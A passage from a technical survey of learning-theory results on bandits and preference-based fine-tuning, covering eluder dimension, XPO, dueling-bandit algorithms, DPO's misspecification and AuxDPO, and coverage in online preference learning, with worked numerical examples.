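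Removing the bias makes the problem easy, but the eluder dimension stays large. Suppose the reward is max(0, θ·x), where θ and x have length 1. Among options whose first coordinate is −1/√2, the first coordinate of θ acts as a bias, so the same construction works in one dimension fewer and the eluder dimension is still exponential. But half of all options now have a positive reward, so a learner that tries random ones soon has enough data to work out θ.

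*Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a two-phase algorithm for sums of k such units with noisy numerical rewards.

1. The learner tries random options and fits the network by least squares. It continues until each estimated weight vector is close enough to a true one, up to a change of sign.
2. It then fixes which units are on for each option, using these estimates. With the on-off pattern fixed, the reward is linear in a longer feature vector, and an ordinary optimistic algorithm for linear bandits takes over. The vector has 2kd coordinates, twice as many as the network has weights, because the extra ones correct any unit whose sign came out wrong.

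Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order kd√T plus a term for the random phase. That term is k^14 d³ times the larger of d⁴ and 1/ν⁸, where ν measures how far the best option is from the boundary at which some unit switches. For k = 2, d = 5 and ν = 0.5, it is about 1.3 billion, ignoring constants. In simulations, Xu and colleagues chose randomly in only 20 of 1,000 rounds and had much lower regret than a linear algorithm and three neural ones. The theorem's random phase therefore seems far longer than necessary.

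The result depends on four restrictions: the network has no biases, each unit's weight vector has length 1, no two units are nearly equal or opposite, and all output weights are 1. Xu and colleagues cite the lower bound of Dong and colleagues as evidence that some such restrictions are unavoidable. The second phase would carry over to comparisons, since the difference between two options' rewards is also linear once the on-off pattern is fixed. The first phase would need a new proof, because a comparison does not provide a numerical reward to fit by least squares.

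### When optimism fails

Optimism can also waste samples on an easy problem. In another result from Dong and colleagues, the true reward is linear, so d noiseless samples in different directions would identify it. But the learner considers all two-layer networks of width d, and some network in this class fits the data so far and has an extra bump somewhere untested. The optimistic learner tests that location, finds no bump, and moves on to another possible one. Each test rules out so few networks that the learner needs exponentially many samples.

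Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, also show that optimism can fail for general function classes. They favour a different measure, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, which determines how much an algorithm should explore and gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. The eluder dimension gives no such lower bound, and the unit without a bias is a counterexample. A better measure cannot help with the unit that has a bias, because the problem itself is hard.

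Dong and colleagues' algorithm looks for a local maximum, an option that no small change improves, rather than the best option overall. Its regret relative to such an option grows as T^(3/4) for two-layer networks. The algorithm estimates slopes from small differences between noiseless rewards, so it does not apply directly to comparisons, whose answers are random.

### What algorithms for comparisons assume

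*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to give an optimistic algorithm for trajectory comparisons with general function classes. Its regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes and depends on the eluder dimensions and covering numbers of the preference and transition classes. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) draws a plausible value function at random instead of choosing the most optimistic one. It obtains a similar rate using the Bellman eluder dimension, a count of surprises in the error of a one-step value update. In single-step problems, that error is just the error in the reward, so the hidden unit with a bias makes this bound uninformative too.

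Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, avoid the eluder dimension. Their algorithm, XPO, modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy π by treating β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Here π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving it. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and a person compares them. XPO then minimises

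α Σ log π(reference response) − Σ log σ(implied reward of winner − implied reward of loser).

The first sum, weighted by α, is an optimism term that pushes probability away from responses the reference policy already gives. The second sum is the usual loss.

This counts as optimism because, for the best penalised policy, β log(π/π_ref) at any response equals that response's true reward minus V, the highest penalised value achievable on the prompt. If the rewards of the reference responses are held fixed, a policy that gives those responses less probability implies a larger V. The extra term therefore favours policies that imply a high reward for some other response.

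Xie and colleagues prove that a term of this kind is necessary. In an example with only two responses, online direct preference optimisation can stay at least ⅛ short of the best penalised value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, because the reference policy almost never gives the better response. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

The identity requires deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, a trajectory can have a high reward through luck, which the policy's action probabilities cannot account for. Text generation satisfies the requirement exactly, since the next state is the old text plus the chosen token.

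XPO's guarantee replaces the eluder dimension with coverability. Coverability is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy in the class gives a response and that response's probability under a fixed distribution, which is chosen to make this largest ratio as small as possible. For a single prompt, it equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response, so it is at most 2 when there are two responses. But if a language model can be trained to give any one of a million responses with probability 0.9, the coverability of the class of all its possible weights is at least 900,000. The error bound is proportional to the square root of coverability.

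Of these conditions, only deterministic transitions are known to hold for language models. Xie and colleagues also bound how far a policy's log-probabilities can move from those of the reference policy, which developers can measure and control. Realizability of the best policy is an assumption. Coverability may be small for a restricted set of policies, but it grows as the network becomes more flexible. The eluder dimension is known not to be small, since one hidden unit is enough to make it exponential.

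### Lopsided comparisons

XPO's error bound also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. The number of comparisons needed under this bound grows as the square of that factor, so R = 5 multiplies the number by about 490 million. Later work shows that this exponential dependence on the range is avoidable, although Xie and colleagues describe it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

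Like κ, the factor comes from lopsided comparisons, which reveal little about the size of the reward gap. But a good learner need not depend on them, because it aims to propose two near-optimal options, where the sigmoid is steep. Analyses of linear rewards exploit this by weighting each past comparison by the slope at its own gap instead of the worst possible slope. This moves κ from the leading term of the regret to a term that hardly grows with T. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods build the weights into a matrix of known features, so they do not extend directly to other reward classes. Kayal and colleagues removed κ for kernels by restricting queries in phases.

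### Changing the opponent

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces SE-POPO, an algorithm that works in stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent policy supplies one response, and the learner looks for responses that have a high probability of beating it. The learner can estimate win probabilities directly from people's choices, so it doesn't need to divide by the slope of the sigmoid.

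But a high win probability against a weak opponent does not guarantee a high reward. If the opponent's reward is 10 below the best, a response that is 5 below the best still beats it 99.3% of the time. SE-POPO therefore makes the improved policy the opponent for the next stage. Suppose, for simplicity, that each policy always gives the same response and that every stage finds one whose win probability is within 0.2 of the best response's. The first stage then finds a response whose reward is at least 1.39 higher than the opponent's. After seven stages, the opponent is at most about 1.25 below the best response. At that distance, the sigmoid is steep enough that a small error in win probability means a small error in reward. The number of stages grows in proportion to the reward range, so the total number of comparisons is polynomial in the range rather than exponential.

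This guarantee covers the final policy but does not bound the reward lost during learning, while people keep seeing responses from a weak opponent. Zhang and colleagues say that a 2026 paper, apparently the published version of this one, controls regret in win probability against a fixed policy. They treat removing κ from ordinary reward regret as still an open problem for general classes.

### Two algorithms for general reward classes

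Two algorithms from September 2026 address that problem. Both keep a set of plausible reward functions, those whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, and differ mainly in how they choose the pair to compare.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose GINOP, which chooses both options x and x′ together to maximise

r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where r̂ is the maximum-likelihood reward and ω is the largest disagreement between plausible functions about the gap between x and x′. SI-CDB, from Zhang and colleagues, first takes the option a with the highest estimated reward. It then chooses an opponent b to maximise r̂(b) plus twice the largest plausible increase in b's reward relative to a.

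The two rules can choose different pairs. Let options A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. Relative to A, B's estimate could be off by up to 0.15 in either direction and C's by up to 0.45, independently. The disagreements ω are then 0.3 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C. GINOP's scores for these pairs are 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, so it compares B with C and leaves out A, the option with the highest estimated reward. SI-CDB starts from A. It then scores B at 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and C at 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so it compares A with C.

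For GINOP, the round's average regret is at most ω(x, x′), where x and x′ are the chosen pair. Replacing x by the best option x* cannot raise the score, so r̂(x*) − r̂(x) is at most ω(x, x′) − ω(x*, x′). The same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The true gaps between x* and the two chosen options exceed the estimated ones by at most ω(x*, x) and ω(x*, x′). When these bounds are added, the ω terms involving x* cancel, so the sum of the two options' regrets is at most 2ω(x, x′).

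The next step removes κ from the leading term. The slope of the sigmoid is ¼ at a gap of zero, and at the chosen pair it is lower by at most half the round's average regret. So a pair where the sigmoid is nearly flat must have large regret, and a learner with low total regret can choose few such pairs. The total regret 𝓡 satisfies 𝓡 ≤ a + b√𝓡, which implies 𝓡 ≤ 2a + 2b². Here a is a sum of disagreements weighted by the slope at each pair, and it grows as √T with no factor of κ. The square of b is a sum of unweighted squared disagreements, which still depends on κ.

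SI-CDB's regret, summed over both options, is at most r̂'s error in estimating the gap between a and b, plus twice the optimistic reward function's error in estimating the same gap. If both errors are small, both options are close to optimal, and the comparison took place where the sigmoid is steep. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires both options to have small regret. If a is the best option and b is poor, the gap is large and the comparison is uninformative, even though a user who sees only a loses nothing.

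Both bounds are clearest for linear rewards. The table assumes d = 10 and rewards between −5 and 5, which gives B = 5 and κ = 22,028. It omits constants and logarithms. A bound becomes informative once it falls below the largest possible regret.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear algorithms | κd√T | 490 million |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 2.2 million |
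| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + κ²d²B² | 61 billion |

SI-CDB's bound grows more slowly with T than those of the earlier algorithms, but it takes far longer to become informative. One of its two factors of κ comes from how the proof handles bad rounds, which are those where the error in the gap exceeds a threshold. The proof uses the worst-case slope both to set this threshold and to count the bad rounds. Defining a bad round as one whose expected excess log loss exceeds 1/(4κ) would remove this factor. On all other rounds, the error in the gap would then be at most about 0.7, which keeps the slope well away from zero, and the number of bad rounds would be proportional to κ. The second term would become κd²B², and the bound would be informative after about 2.8 million rounds.

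### The dispute over localisation

SI-CDB's proof relies on a local version of the eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues call a differently defined local version vacuous for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

The idea comes from *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), which starts with a negative result. If errors are measured by expected excess log loss, the ordinary eluder dimension of a logistic model grows exponentially with the reward range S. Any regret bound with this dimension in its leading term would reintroduce κ. However, the exponent in the lower bound is the smaller of S and d − 1, divided by about 4,300, so the exponential factor reaches 2 only when S is about 3,000. The result therefore proves almost nothing for realistic ranges, though it does show that no proof can avoid the problem for all S.

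According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the 2025 version of the paper avoided exponential growth by considering only reward functions close to the truth on every option. The regret bound then needed an extra term for the rounds in which the learner's optimistic function was outside this set. But a function can be accurate on every option the learner tries and very wrong about one it never tries. Such a function is outside the set in every round, so the extra term can be as large as T, and the bound guarantees nothing.

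The corrected definition in Bakhtiari and colleagues keeps the whole class and restricts the tolerance instead, counting surprises only for tolerances between ε and an upper limit. The extra term now counts rounds in which the loss on the option tried exceeds the limit. The learner's data include these options, so the number of such rounds is at most a multiple of the local dimension divided by the limit. According to a notice on the paper, the correction revises a definition, and in the acknowledgements Bakhtiari and colleagues thank Marc Abeille, who co-wrote GINOP, for pointing out a serious error. The objection to the earlier version therefore seems right, but it does not affect SI-CDB, which uses the corrected definition.

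For linear rewards, a limit of order 1/κ removes the exponential growth. Suppose a reward function fits the earlier data but has a large loss on a new option. We can move its parameters in a straight line towards the true ones until the loss on the new option is just above the tolerance. Because the log loss is convex in the parameters, this does not increase the losses on the earlier data. The function is then so close to the true one on all these options that the sigmoid has nearly the same slope for both, so the linear count of about d log(1/ε) applies.

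GINOP's own definition gives the same result without an upper limit. It measures the fit to earlier comparisons by excess log loss, but measures the error on the new pair by the squared error times the slope at the true gap. For linear rewards, this is equivalent to multiplying each pair's features by the square root of that slope, and the count is again about d log(1/ε).

### Local dimensions for networks

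The straight-line argument does not carry over to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights. This matters for the ReLU unit with a bias. If we compare each of the well-separated options from the earlier construction with the origin, where all the units output zero, the reward gap equals the option's reward. Each comparison can therefore be a surprise, just as each option was. The number of surprises increases as the tolerance shrinks, so an upper limit on the tolerance does not help.

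Ignoring constants, at the tolerances in the two theorems, GINOP's dimension for this unit grows at least as fast as T^(d−1), and SI-CDB's at least as fast as T^((d−1)/4). GINOP's regret bound therefore grows at least as fast as T when the input has two or more coordinates, and SI-CDB's does when it has five or more. As a result, neither theorem covers ordinary networks with biases. This is not a flaw in the algorithms, because no method can learn the unit quickly.

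GINOP's bound for kernels does not cover the wide-network approximation either. Its κ term contains the cube of the information gain, which is a log-determinant like the effective dimension. This term grows more slowly than T only if β, the eigenvalue exponent from the kernel analysis, is above 3, but β is at most 2 for a two-layer ReLU network. The older analysis of neural dueling bandits only requires β to be above 2, although κ multiplies its leading term.

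Ben Yahmed and colleagues also found that GINOP had lower regret than the two neural dueling bandit algorithms on a cosine reward, with 30 options, 2,000 rounds and 20 repetitions. In a kernel test, its regret was similar to that of Kayal and colleagues' algorithm, the only earlier method in that test whose bound avoids κ. These results support choosing pairs jointly and avoiding κ in the exploration bonus. The neural results are evidence about the algorithm but not its regret bound, because no one has bounded the eluder dimension of the network it trained.

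## What changes when the policy is fitted directly to comparisons?

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons in one stage, in 2023. If the policy is log-linear and the reward is linear in the same features, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward first. If the policy class is too small to contain the optimum, the result depends on which pairs people compared. DPO also needs good responses to compare. Even with log-linear policies, the computation needed to find them depends on how often the base model (the model before preference training) already produces them.

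### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

For a given prompt, the usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

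J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π* if the policy class contains it, as the derivation requires. Otherwise, the best available policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*, and its log-ratios no longer reproduce the reward.

If the condition holds, we can put the formula for r into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels from the reward gap, and the DPO loss for one comparison is

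−log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implied reward. Suppose π_ref gives two responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, training moves both to 0.5, and β = 0.5. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × ln(2.5/0.625) ≈ 0.69, so the predicted probability that the first response wins is two in three.

### Convex for log-linear policies

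Let h be the implied reward gap between the winner and the loser. For a log-linear policy with features ψ and parameters θ, the normalising sum cancels too, so h = βθ·x − c. Here x is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, and c depends only on the reference policy. The matrix of second derivatives of −log σ(h) is

β²σ′(h) xxᵀ,

which is never negative in any direction. The loss is therefore convex, as in the logistic regression for a linear reward. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove that gradient descent then reduces the squared error by a factor of about 1 − β/n per step. With n = 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, reducing it by a factor of e takes about 100,000 steps.

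For a neural policy, h is a nonlinear function of the weights, and the matrix becomes

σ′(h) ∇h∇hᵀ − σ(−h) ∇²h.

As with a nonlinear reward, the second term can make the curvature negative. Its weight σ(−h) is the policy's predicted probability that people would prefer the answer they rejected, which is ½ for every comparison at the start of training. If we average over which answer people might choose in a pair, the weight on ∇²h becomes the predicted win probability minus the true one. The second term therefore averages to zero where the predicted probabilities are correct, but they are not correct at the start of training.

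A toy network with one weight in each of two layers shows the size of the effect. Let the score gap between two responses be uv, starting from u = v = 1, so that h = β(uv − 1). When both weights increase equally, the first term contributes a curvature of β²/2 and the second −β/2. With β = 0.1, these are 0.005 and −0.05, so the loss curves downwards where training begins. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, and the second term is larger throughout that range in this example. This loss still has no bad local minima, but convexity can no longer rule them out for larger networks.

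### How DPO compares with fitting a reward first

Nika and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage route, which they call RLHF, for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. They measure suboptimality against the highest-reward policy, so the penalty adds to the suboptimality of both methods. The table omits coverage factors, κ and logarithms.

| Source of error | Reward model first | DPO |
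|---|---|---|
| Finitely many comparisons | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| The penalty | At most about β KL(best policy‖π_ref) | The same |
| A reward that is not linear | 2ε_app | The smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β KL(π_θ*‖π*) |

In the last row, ε_app is the largest error of the best linear reward, and π_θ* is the best log-linear policy under the penalty.

Nika and colleagues conclude from the first row that, with equal dimensions, the reward model does better on small samples and DPO on large ones. With β = 0.1 and d = 768, the two terms are equal at d/β² = 76,800 comparisons. But if the policy and reward use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear, the two methods solve the same logistic regression. The fitted reward parameters are β times the change in the policy parameters, and the DPO policy is the penalised optimum for that reward. Unless a limit on parameter size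 affects either fit, the policies are identical, so both bounds apply to both methods.

The term d/(βn) follows from the formula for J. The penalised suboptimality of a policy π̂ is exactly β KL(π̂‖π*), and for log-linear policies the divergence grows like the square of the parameter error. An error of size √(d/n) in the reward parameters becomes √(d/n)/β in the policy parameters. Squaring this and multiplying by β gives d/(βn). A larger β reduces this term but increases the loss of reward caused by the penalty. For DPO, the best β and the resulting total error are both of order √(d_P/n).

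The two guarantees still differ when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. With 100,000 comparisons, 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the bounds are about 0.01 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO. The reward is more likely to need fewer features in problems with several steps. In the earlier three-action example, the reward was linear in three features, but a log-linear policy could not favour the middle action without a fourth. Nika and colleagues extend DPO to deterministic multi-step problems by fitting how often the agent visits each state and action, and the same contrast between reward and policy dimensions appears there.

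### When the reward model is wrong

DPO's apparent advantage in the last row of the table, where its error can shrink as β does while the reward model's error is permanent, depends on the theorem's assumption that the log-linear class contains the penalised optimum. Under that assumption, the policy features can represent the reward, so a reward model that used the same features would have no permanent error either.

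Without that assumption, lowering β may not help. By the formula for J, the best log-linear policy falls short of the best penalised value by β KL(π_θ*‖π*). As β goes to zero, this gap approaches the reward lost because the class contains no better policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others, depending on which model class is misspecified.

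Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the damage when the reward class is wrong but the policy can be anything. Their learner observes numerical rewards. In each round it fits a reward function by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty and misspecification, and samples from π_ref exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The regret against the best penalised policy over T rounds is of order

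(1/β) × (complexity of the reward class × logarithms + Tζ²),

where ζ is the largest error of the best reward function in the class. Here complexity is a version of the eluder dimension.

Misspecification therefore adds about ζ²/β to the penalised loss per round, instead of an amount proportional to ζ. With ζ = 0.1, this is 0.01 for β = 1 and 0.1 for β = 0.1. As in d/(βn), the square appears because the penalised loss is a KL divergence, which grows like the square of the reward error. The advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.05, the added loss equals the 2ε_app in the table, ignoring constants.

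For episodes of H steps, the misspecification term becomes H³Tζ²/β, which is 1,000 times as large at H = 10 as at H = 1. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input, although a second algorithm removes this requirement by trying a range of values. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work.

### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

With DPO, a policy class that is too small causes a different problem. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implied reward r that minimises

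Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) × KL(true win probability‖win probability under r).

If the class can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which pair DPO fits well.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so no θ fits all three gaps between the true rewards. The table shows the results for β = 1. The first three rows assume that one pair makes up nearly all of the data, with enough comparisons of the other pairs to learn every reward.

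| Data or policy | θ | Probability of a₂ | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a₁ against a₃ | 1 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Mostly a₁ against a₂ | −0.5 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Mostly a₂ against a₃ | −2 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| All pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.0 | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

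When people mostly compare a₁ with a₃, DPO raises the probability of a₁ to match their answers. This automatically lowers the probability of a₂, the best response, and the policy ends up worse than the reference policy. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the best policy in the class however often each pair was compared. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, and the calculation assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, so the cause is not poor coverage, noise or incomplete training.

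### Auxiliary variables

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a free variable δ(y) to the implied reward of each response y in the data. Without a restriction, these variables could fit all of people's choices and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore require that the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses be zero. When β is large, adding such a δ to the reward does not change which policy in the class is best.

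In the example, the condition is δ(a₁) = δ(a₂). The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of an implied reward (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and auxiliary variables (1.5, 1.5, 0). All three gaps fit exactly, so AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5/β whichever pairs dominate the data. For β = 10, θ is −0.050, close to the true optimum of −0.053. For β = 1, θ is −0.5 instead of −1.0, but the penalised objective is 1.12, still much better than DPO's worst result of 0.58. The theorem covers only large β, when the policy stays close to the reference.

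In practice, AuxDPO uses one variable per response in the dataset and replaces the strict condition with a penalty. A language model usually has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so the gradients at those responses are usually linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and a very strong penalty turns AuxDPO back into DPO. A policy that is linear in so many weights could also fit the observed rewards exactly. The theory is therefore about datasets with more distinct responses than the model has weights, which is unusual in language model training.

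Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
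| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO was less accurate than the original model in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO improved in all ten. However, IPO gained more than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro when Llama 3.2 1B was trained on UltraFeedback. These results support AuxDPO as a method, but they do not show that it works by correcting misspecification. A more direct test would change the mix of compared pairs and check whether DPO's policy changes more than AuxDPO's.

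### Finding good responses takes computation

A convex loss makes it easy to fit the comparisons already collected, but the learner still has to generate useful responses to compare. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count the responses that receive feedback and the responses the model has to generate. Their policies are log-linear, and the learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best penalised policy to its probability under the base model.

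XPO needs only a number of evaluated responses polynomial in d, however large C is. But its optimism term makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and no one knows how to minimise it in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues prove that some dependence on C is unavoidable in computation. In their worst case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and d at least β^(−3), any algorithm must either collect feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of samples of order

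min(C, e^(1/(2β))).

For β = 0.05 the second quantity is about 22,000. The proof uses a problem with one good response that the base model rarely produces. The learner can sample from the base model until that response appears, which takes about C samples. Alternatively, it can change the policy's parameters to make the response more likely, but this works only if the parameters point almost exactly in the right direction, and finding that direction takes a number of tries exponential in d.

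Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit by generating many responses and requesting feedback on few.

1. It samples pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only when the difference between their features is novel, by the same measure as in the elliptical potential lemma. The lemma limits the number of such pairs, however many the algorithm generates.
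2. It fits a linear reward by least squares and ignores the estimate in directions that the chosen pairs do not cover.
3. It samples from the resulting policy by generating responses from the base model and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). It collects rewards for these responses and repeats the fit.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a suboptimality of ε, the algorithm needs feedback on about d²/(β min(ε, β)) responses, and the number of responses it generates is about C/β² times the square of that number. With d = 10, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 300, that means feedback on 10,000 responses and 3 × 10^12 generated responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each response from the final policy also takes about C samples from the base model. The guarantee is for numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues state that the method extends readily to comparisons.

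This extra sampling seems essential. Foster and colleagues also show that if an algorithm explores only with log-linear policies and returns one, as XPO does, it cannot both use few evaluations and run in polynomial time. If the best penalised policy can be written token by token, coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole responses.

### Coverage can improve during training

The coefficient C describes the base model, but a learner that samples from its current policy changes the coverage of its data as it trains. *Coverage Improvement* analyses the simplest version of online DPO. In each round, the learner samples pairs from its current policy, obtains comparisons and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch, keeping the original reference policy throughout.

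The proof tracks the distance r between the fitted parameters and the true ones. After a batch of n comparisons, the squared distance is proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is now the worst coverage, measured through features, of any policy within distance r of the target. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target and has better coverage. This makes the next batch more informative, and the distance shrinks geometrically.

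The online method needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of about max(R²/ε², C(R)) comparisons, to get from a starting distance of up to R to a distance of ε. Any offline method that uses only responses from the base model needs about C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For R = 7, C(R) can be about e^7 ≈ 1,100, so with ε = 0.1 the totals are about 110,000 comparisons offline and 21,000 online. These figures leave out dimension factors of d² offline and at least d³ online, as well as a constant of about 2,800 in the online theorem. The online method's advantage is therefore certain only when coverage is very poor and the target distance is very small.

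The first batch must still be at least as large as the coverage. Replacing half of each batch with responses from a fixed, carefully designed distribution removes this requirement and takes only two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons. This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because calculating the distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

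### Coverage can also collapse

Fitting a log-linear policy to comparisons is a convex problem, but maximising its expected reward is not. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, can lose good coverage even as the expected reward rises.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 0.17, 0.73 and 0.10. The average reward is 0.827. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. That product is 0.029 for the best response and 0.053 for the second-best, so the second-best response's score rises more. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.829, but the best response's probability falls slightly.

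In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, this loss becomes exponential. The base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6, so 26 samples would include it with probability above 99%. Yet before REINFORCE settles within ε of the best reward, the probability of the best response falls to exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c. Getting there takes at least on the order of exp(c/√ε)/√ε steps. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent the collapse.

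This is evidence against the gradient domination condition that Gaur and colleagues assume, in which the constant is fixed. For softmax policies, the constant in known inequalities of this kind depends on how well the current policy covers the optimal one, so it can become exponentially small during training even if it is reasonable at the start.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues recommend strongly penalising departures from the most recent policy instead of weakly penalising departures from the base model. With penalty weight β, the target in each stage is the current policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Each target is close to the current policy, so it is easier to reach. After t exact stages, the policy is proportional to π_base exp(t × reward/β), and its suboptimality is at most (β log C)/t, where C is now the average over prompts of one over the base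 model's probability of giving an optimal response.

The stages need not be exact. If every policy is close enough to its target in KL divergence, the bound after T stages is β log(2C)/T, and on most prompts every policy gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model. With C = 6 and β = 1, reaching a suboptimality of 0.01 takes 249 stages, with each policy within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10^(−9) of its target. That tolerance is far stricter than anyone could verify for a language model, but a looser one may also be enough.

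*Coverage Improvement* warns against the same resets. After many stages, the policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-reward response, so it no longer reflects how close people's preferences were. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.9, people prefer the first only 52.5% of the time, but after 100 stages with β = 1 the policy is 22,000 times as likely to produce it as the second. Huang and colleagues want this outcome because they measure success by expected reward, whereas *Coverage Improvement* aims for the optimum of the penalised objective, which keeps the original reference policy.

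Only some of the results in these two papers require log-linear policies. In the table, reward distillation means training the policy to match a reward model's scores for pairs of responses, and PPO means a simplified version of that algorithm with resets.

| Result | Policies covered | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric convergence of online DPO | Log-linear, containing the target | Comparisons |
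| Two rounds with a designed distribution | Log-linear, containing the target | Comparisons |
| Faster rates for online reward distillation | General classes | Reward model scores |
| Coverage collapse | One parameter per response, a special case of log-linear | Exact gradients of the reward |
| Resets preserve coverage | Any policies close enough to their targets | Numerical rewards |
| Samples and gradient steps for PPO without clipping | Log-linear, with a reward linear in the same features | Numerical rewards |
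| Samples for PPO with clipping | Any finite class containing every target | Numerical rewards |

For log-linear policies, PPO without clipping needs about C/ε³ gradient steps and Cd/ε³ samples when features and reward parameters have length at most 1. With C = 6, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 6 million steps and 60 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result for PPO with clipping could apply to a neural policy, but it bounds only the number of samples and assumes the optimiser nearly solves every stage. It also requires the policy class to contain each stage's exact target, much as the DPO derivation requires it to contain π*.
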